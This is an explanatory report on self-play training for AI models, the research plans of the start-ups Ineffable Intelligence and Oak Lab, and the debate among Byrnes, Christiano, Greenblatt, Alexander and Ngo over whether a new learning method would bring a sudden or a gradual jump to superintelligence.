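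Training the two roles together is also difficult because each keeps changing the other's target. *DARC* (2026) uses a simple model in which the chance of solving a question is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), and the question-writer aims for 50%. A question of difficulty 2 meets that target when the solver's ability is 2. If training raises the solver's ability to 4, the chance rises to 88% and the same question is too easy. *DARC* argues that training both roles together is inherently unstable and proposes separating them.

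*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that weaker models often stopped improving within a few rounds. Its problem-writer also sometimes produced poor tasks that passed the automatic checks. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a systematic study that describes such failures as normal. According to that study, self-play collapses by default unless the developer both controls which data enters training and ties the reward to something outside the model.

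### Problems that no program can check

Even with Lean's exact checking, AlphaProof improved unevenly. With the most compute, it solved about 76% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangements). Both problems it failed in 2024 were in combinatorics. The translator was also much weaker in combinatorics, where 33% of its sample translations were correct, compared with 81% in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on, although the subject could also be harder for it in other ways.

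Competition problems also use a fixed stock of mathematical ideas. Hubert and colleagues say research mathematics would require new concepts and a sense of which ones are interesting, and Lean cannot check either. Absolute Zero's gains carried over from code to mathematics, but a computer can check answers in both subjects, so this is only weak evidence that the gains would carry over to writing, management or law.

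Several projects have tried to extend the loop to such work. *G-Zero* (2026) proposes self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge lets the solver practise on tasks without an answer key, but a judge that comes from the same model may share the solver's mistakes. *Dr. Zero* (2026) instead trains models to answer questions with a search engine, so their rewards depend partly on documents outside the model. It needs no human-written training questions, but what it can learn depends on what people have already written.

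## Proposed systems that would learn without imitating humans

AlphaProof and Absolute Zero practised on problems that computers had written or translated, but both started from networks already trained to imitate human text and code. Two young companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab, want to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience. People disagree about whether such AI would improve gradually or in a sudden jump, and most of those debating it don't work at either company.

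### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver left Google DeepMind around the end of 2025 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in essentially every field. He is relying on reinforcement learning rather than language models.

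Silver's plan follows his 2025 essay with Richard Sutton. Agents would use world models, simulations that let them predict the consequences of an action before taking it. AlphaZero could look ahead because it had the exact rules of its games. Nobody can write down the rules of a business or a hospital, so an agent would also have to learn its simulation, and errors in the simulation would lead to bad plans. Silver's approach therefore depends on simulations that are accurate enough to learn from and need little enough computing power to run very many times.

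Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for training, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 program that could beat the world's best players at the video game StarCraft II.

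If Ineffable spent all its funding on compute, it could pay for about two training runs the size of Grok 4's, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what that run cost. A new company can therefore rent much of the hardware that others built for language models, so a new method no longer has to come from a large company to get a large training run quickly.

None of this is evidence that the method works. Ineffable confirmed the hires to Kahn but declined to comment further, and the superintelligence it aims to build is still only a plan. The best evidence for the approach remains the founders' earlier work on games, where practice was fast and every game had a clear result.

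### Oak Lab

In July 2026, Sutton announced his own company, Oak Lab, which he founded in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, an AI company started by the game developer John Carmack. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, they left to rethink deep learning entirely. Sutton thinks today's deep-learning methods need fundamentally new ideas, and calls them "weak and inefficient" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

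Developers usually train a language model and then leave its weights fixed while people use it. Oak Lab wants algorithms that never stop learning, and that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. That rules out experience replay. The deep Q-network performed far worse without it, so Oak Lab needs another way to keep learning stable.

The founders also object to synthetic data, which is training data generated by a computer. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they call it "a big mistake". They believe the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. If so, an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation, and the agent has to keep correcting it.

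If they are right, an agent that practises in a fixed simulator will eventually learn the simulator's mistakes. This is a serious worry for a system meant to run a farm or treat patients, but a weaker objection to generated problems in mathematics and programming, where Lean and Python check the answers exactly.

A well-known obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before when it trains on new material. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that he and colleagues published before Oak Lab existed. The algorithm regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. This keeps the network able to learn new things but does not necessarily preserve what it has already learned, so the algorithm alone does not establish that forgetting can be cured.

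Oak Lab hopes "one day" to build an agent with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

If such an agent could run on existing chips, success would leave an enormous overhang, because a one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million agents. But each agent would learn in real time, so it would need a year to gain a year's experience no matter how many chips its owner had. A fast jump would require either many copies that pool what they learn or faster practice in a simulator, and Sutton and Javed doubt that a simulator can capture enough of the world.

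### Byrnes's case for a sharp jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that somebody will eventually discover a learning method that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, and perhaps within a week. "Foom" is slang for such a rapid rise. Byrnes calls this method brain-like AGI and guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes views the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that begins with random settings and consists of about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with this same design, unmodified. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. He also believes language models will never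 reach superintelligence, with or without reinforcement learning, but he does not argue for this in the post.

Byrnes reasons that if the brain can learn so much, the right algorithm should need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system from scratch to human level. He also expects the training to take at least 1,000 times less compute than language models were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². The largest training runs now use more than 10²⁶ operations, enough for 5,000 runs of that size. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a run in a couple of weeks.

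Byrnes's most distinctive argument is about when the new method would start to look impressive. Language models became capable quickly because they could copy what people had already written, and he thinks this will limit them later. He argues that children don't learn this way. A group of children who had never encountered a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model that had never trained on grammatical text would not start producing it.

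A system that cannot copy human answers has to work its way up to them, so it will be worse than existing chatbots for a long time, and few people will use it or pay attention to it. Before it can do intellectual work that language models cannot, its developers have to solve nearly all the problems that might have kept it from superintelligence, so little work is left once it looks impressive. He compares this to AlphaZero, which went quickly from skilled to superhuman.

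Byrnes therefore estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, where 30 is equivalent to 15 people working for two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, by his account implies millions of person-years for the same gap. In calendar time, he allows for two years at most. At the low end, a single training run could be the first to pass both points. Such a fast transition would not require AI systems that improve their own design, although he thinks they could shorten it further.

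The estimate depends on the premise that a system needs almost the same abilities to be useful at all as to be superhuman. If a half-finished version could already do valuable work, people would notice it, invest in it and improve it over a longer period.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects such half-finished versions. His forecast, which Byrnes disputes, is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even on this "gradual" path the world economy would be growing far faster than it ever has. But the world would have several years of obvious warning.

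Developers who lack one ingredient of human intelligence can often compensate with another. A computer program can run faster than a brain, use more memory or work as thousands of copies. If these advantages are easy to add, developers will add them early, and the program will become useful while it is still worse than people in important ways. Christiano's view also implies that if a much better method were easy to find, someone should already have found it, since it would be worth so much money.

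Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a valuable breakthrough for years, but he gives a few examples, including suitcases with wheels and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. Nobody has proved it, but the proof need not be long and complicated, because people can take a long time to find an elegant idea.

Byrnes's main reply to Christiano is that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck took a long time to fix. That bottleneck would have to let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research, and Byrnes can't think of a plausible candidate. He adds that researchers who got stuck could consult roughly 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He calls these papers a "neuroscience overhang" because people could quickly use the details in them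 once they understood the brain's basic method.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that efficiency would be the bottleneck. He thinks the first useful version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that researchers would take a while to reduce that. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

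Greenblatt also rejects the inference that a system with a simple core could be developed quickly. He writes that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research. He thinks the brain is considerably more complicated than a language model. Byrnes replies that people tend to overstate the brain's complexity.

Another commenter adds an argument from evolution, which can build a brain only through small changes that each help an animal survive. If the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, each was presumably useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should be useful too, though it might, for example, be very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker.

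But researchers who copy the brain may not add its parts in the order they evolved. A third commenter compares this to taking apart a modern steam engine and copying it piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but the copy may not move until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes accepts that early versions will work less well than later ones, but he argues that they will not yet do anything impressive that language models can't do. Better language models support his argument by raising that threshold, which leaves less distance between it and superintelligence. But they also make the new method less likely to surprise an unprepared world, because language models would already be doing much of the world's intellectual work by then.

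### Whether developers could mix in imitation

Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers can combine nearly any learning method with imitation. Even if the brain uses little imitation, developers could modify a brain-like algorithm and spend 10²⁶ operations training it on the best human data. The resulting system would become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and would improve more smoothly from there. Developers might also attach an early version of the new method to a language model.

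Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with understanding. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She says "Huh?" and tries to find out what he meant. A language model trained repeatedly on such a remark becomes more likely to produce it in the same situation, whether or not it makes sense. Byrnes argues that if Alice automatically repeated Bob, she would probably understand less.

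He accepts that predicting other people is useful. Alice, for example, benefits from knowing what Bob would say, as long as she doesn't have to say it herself. Greenblatt replies that it matters little whether this is called prediction or imitation. If data from people helps a system become competent sooner, the system will pass through the human range more gradually. Language models also learn more than how to repeat text, since training on a random collection of programs makes them better at many other tasks.

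Experiments with Go support Greenblatt on this point. AlphaGo Master began by imitating human players and still finished only slightly weaker than AlphaGo Zero. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so practice could correct any bad habits the program had copied. Byrnes's worry is more plausible in subjects where results don't quickly expose a misunderstanding.

Byrnes's fallback argument is that adding imitation would produce something no better than a language model. If so, the mixture would never cross his threshold, and his forecast of a sharp jump after that threshold would still stand. But a single mixed system that clearly outperformed language models and then improved slowly would be strong evidence against him.

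Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this analogy suggests a different future from the one Byrnes expects. Language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. That would still be a jump in capability, but a small group with a few chips could not cause it.

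### How much compute the first useful version would need

The size of the jump depends heavily on how much compute the method uses when it first becomes useful. Greenblatt places a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above, so the program has to gain 5.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, after correcting for how a single training run makes progress look too fast. For AI catching up with the best people in general, he expects about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

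The table shows how much more compute the climb would take at different rates, and how long that increase would take with compute growing at its usual fourfold a year. The first row uses Greenblatt's own rounded range, and the others divide 5.5 by the gain.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute needed | Ordinary growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 standard deviations (AlphaZero) | 30–300 times | 2.5–4.1 years |
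| 1.2 (Greenblatt's expectation for general AI) | about 38,000 times | 7.6 years |
| 4–6 (possible but unlikely, in his view) | 8–24 times | 1.5–2.3 years |

Better algorithms would shorten all these periods, but spare compute could shorten them much more. If a method reaches the level of a skilled person with Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations, developers could immediately use 5,000 times as much compute. That is more than enough for the full gain in the first and third rows, and in the second row it would provide about 4.4 of the 5.5 standard deviations. Even if returns are as modest as Greenblatt estimates, the jump would be huge.

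Greenblatt's prediction about efficiency leads to the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the same post estimates the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. If the first useful version needs 1,000 times as much, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is already on the scale of the largest training runs. Developers would have little spare compute, so further progress would have to come from new chips and better algorithms.

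So the disagreement about a jump is mostly about this starting point. Byrnes bases his figure on his understanding of what the brain computes, while Greenblatt bases his on the history of technology, in which people usually get an expensive, inefficient version working first. AlphaGo fits that history, since its early versions used far more hardware than later programs needed. But Greenblatt allows that developers could scale up quickly if the big data centres for language models were still available.

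The same comment estimates that a training run with a human lifetime's worth of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many small teams can therefore afford experiments at that scale. If a cheap method exists, this makes it more likely to be discovered, but also less likely to stay hidden for long.

### Greenblatt's odds

In another comment, Greenblatt puts numbers on several kinds of sudden progress.

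| Event | His estimate |
|---|---|
| A small team with less compute than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | about 3% |
| A sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress comes before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| Such an advance comes at any point before vastly superhuman AI | about 20% |

The 3% estimate covers only the extreme case that Byrnes's subtitle calls a "brain in a box in a basement". It assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that other developers are not deliberately holding back. Greenblatt doesn't consider it stable and would raise it slightly out of respect for people who disagree with him.

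Greenblatt defines a two-year jump as an improvement of perhaps 400 times in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. That is a twentyfold gain each year from hardware and algorithms together. An invention that delivered the whole gain through better algorithms would be about 5.5 years ahead of a trend in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year (log 400 ÷ log 3). By that measure it would be a larger discontinuity than the transformer, even if developers had discovered the transformer late. He thinks people who work on AI safety pay too little attention to this possibility.

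He also counts the enormous investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence for gradual progress over a sudden leap, because only theories of gradual progress predicted it. Someone who had thought both views equally likely should now give the sudden leap a one in three chance, while someone who was 90% sure of it should still be 82% sure. This reasoning assumes that investment in language models is evidence about whatever method comes next, and Byrnes would say it is very weak evidence.

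### A new method that starts where the old one stalls

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far away because language models can't reach it. He replies that a new paradigm might come soon, and that progress might continue through the switch at about the same rate.

To estimate how soon, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. One simple formula that matches his figures is:

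**chance of a new breakthrough within t years = t ÷ (a + t)**

Here a is the number of years since the last breakthrough of the same importance. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For something as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within about sixteen. He expects the wait to be shorter than this, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI will increasingly help them.

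A rule this simple is little help in predicting any particular invention. It assumes that nothing is known about the problem except how long ago the last breakthrough came, and the result depends on which past events count as breakthroughs. It is still a useful argument against being confident that a new method is decades away.

Alexander then makes the overhang argument that developers could use the invention quickly. They spent most of the years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that work is now done. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

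Yet he does not conclude that capability would jump. Companies have no reason to risk a new method while bigger language models keep improving. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they test ideas they already have, followed by more progress "from wherever it left off". Companies would switch only after the old method had stalled, so most of the new method's early gain would make up for the pause. Under AI Impacts' definition, making up lost progress in this way is not a discontinuity.

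This forecast depends on the new method being roughly as good as language models when companies adopt it, and on it turning additional compute into capability at roughly the old rate. Astral Codex Ten gives no strong reason to expect the old rate to continue. AlexNet also took over when hand-designed systems had nearly stopped improving, but the winning ImageNet error rate then fell several times as fast as before. Progress could speed up in the same way if the new method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

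A company that waits until language models stall, as Alexander describes, will find the new method only if it already looks promising. Byrnes expects the crucial method to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds, so companies might not have it ready to test.

### Breakthroughs that people overlook

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has examined what happens to an overhang when people are slow to notice a breakthrough. He was responding to Christiano's argument about human evolution. Our ancestors became vastly more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which might suggest that AI will make a similar jump.

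Christiano answers that evolution selected animals for how many offspring they left, not for their ability to build a civilisation, so it could miss simple changes that would have made culture possible much sooner. But AI developers select systems for usefulness at every stage, so they should find helpful changes early, and progress should be more gradual.

Ngo finds this plausible but far from certain. Some abilities may become valuable suddenly even if nobody has overlooked anything. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) generations on average. A small increase in p, from 90% to 95%, gives people an average of 20 generations to build on the skill instead of 10. If AI systems have thresholds like this, steady work on making them useful could still produce abrupt results.

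He is also less confident than Christiano that developers will do better than evolution. He gives only about a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of them. Computers keep improving while an idea is neglected, which creates an overhang for whoever returns to it.

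The delay makes the eventual jump larger if compute and insight are complements, because an idea is then worth more when more compute is available. If they are substitutes, extra compute can make up for a missing idea, so progress continues without it and the idea adds less when it comes. Ngo suspects that compute and insight have become more complementary in AI as researchers rely less on hand-coded knowledge, but he stresses that he is very uncertain.

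The transformer's advantage over older networks grew about 15-fold as compute increased a thousandfold. If a new method's advantage grew at the same rate, each year of delay would add about half a year of normal algorithmic progress to the size of the discontinuity, and a ten-year delay would add about five years. This assumes that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year.

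One objection to Ngo is that even clumsy developers can avoid evolution's mistake, because they test whether their systems are useful and keep the ones that are, while evolution was not selecting for culture at all. The objection is strongest for ideas that help a little in small experiments. It is weaker for ideas that help only at large scale and for methods that look useless until they are nearly finished.

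Large companies may be especially likely to miss ideas of that kind. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to start his own company, told an interviewer that fundamental research on continual learning was no longer possible at a business as commercial as OpenAI. Investors who share this frustration have funded people who want to try something else. Oak Lab could find a better learning algorithm in small experiments but miss an advantage that appears only in large ones, whereas Ineffable has enough money to run large experiments to look for it.
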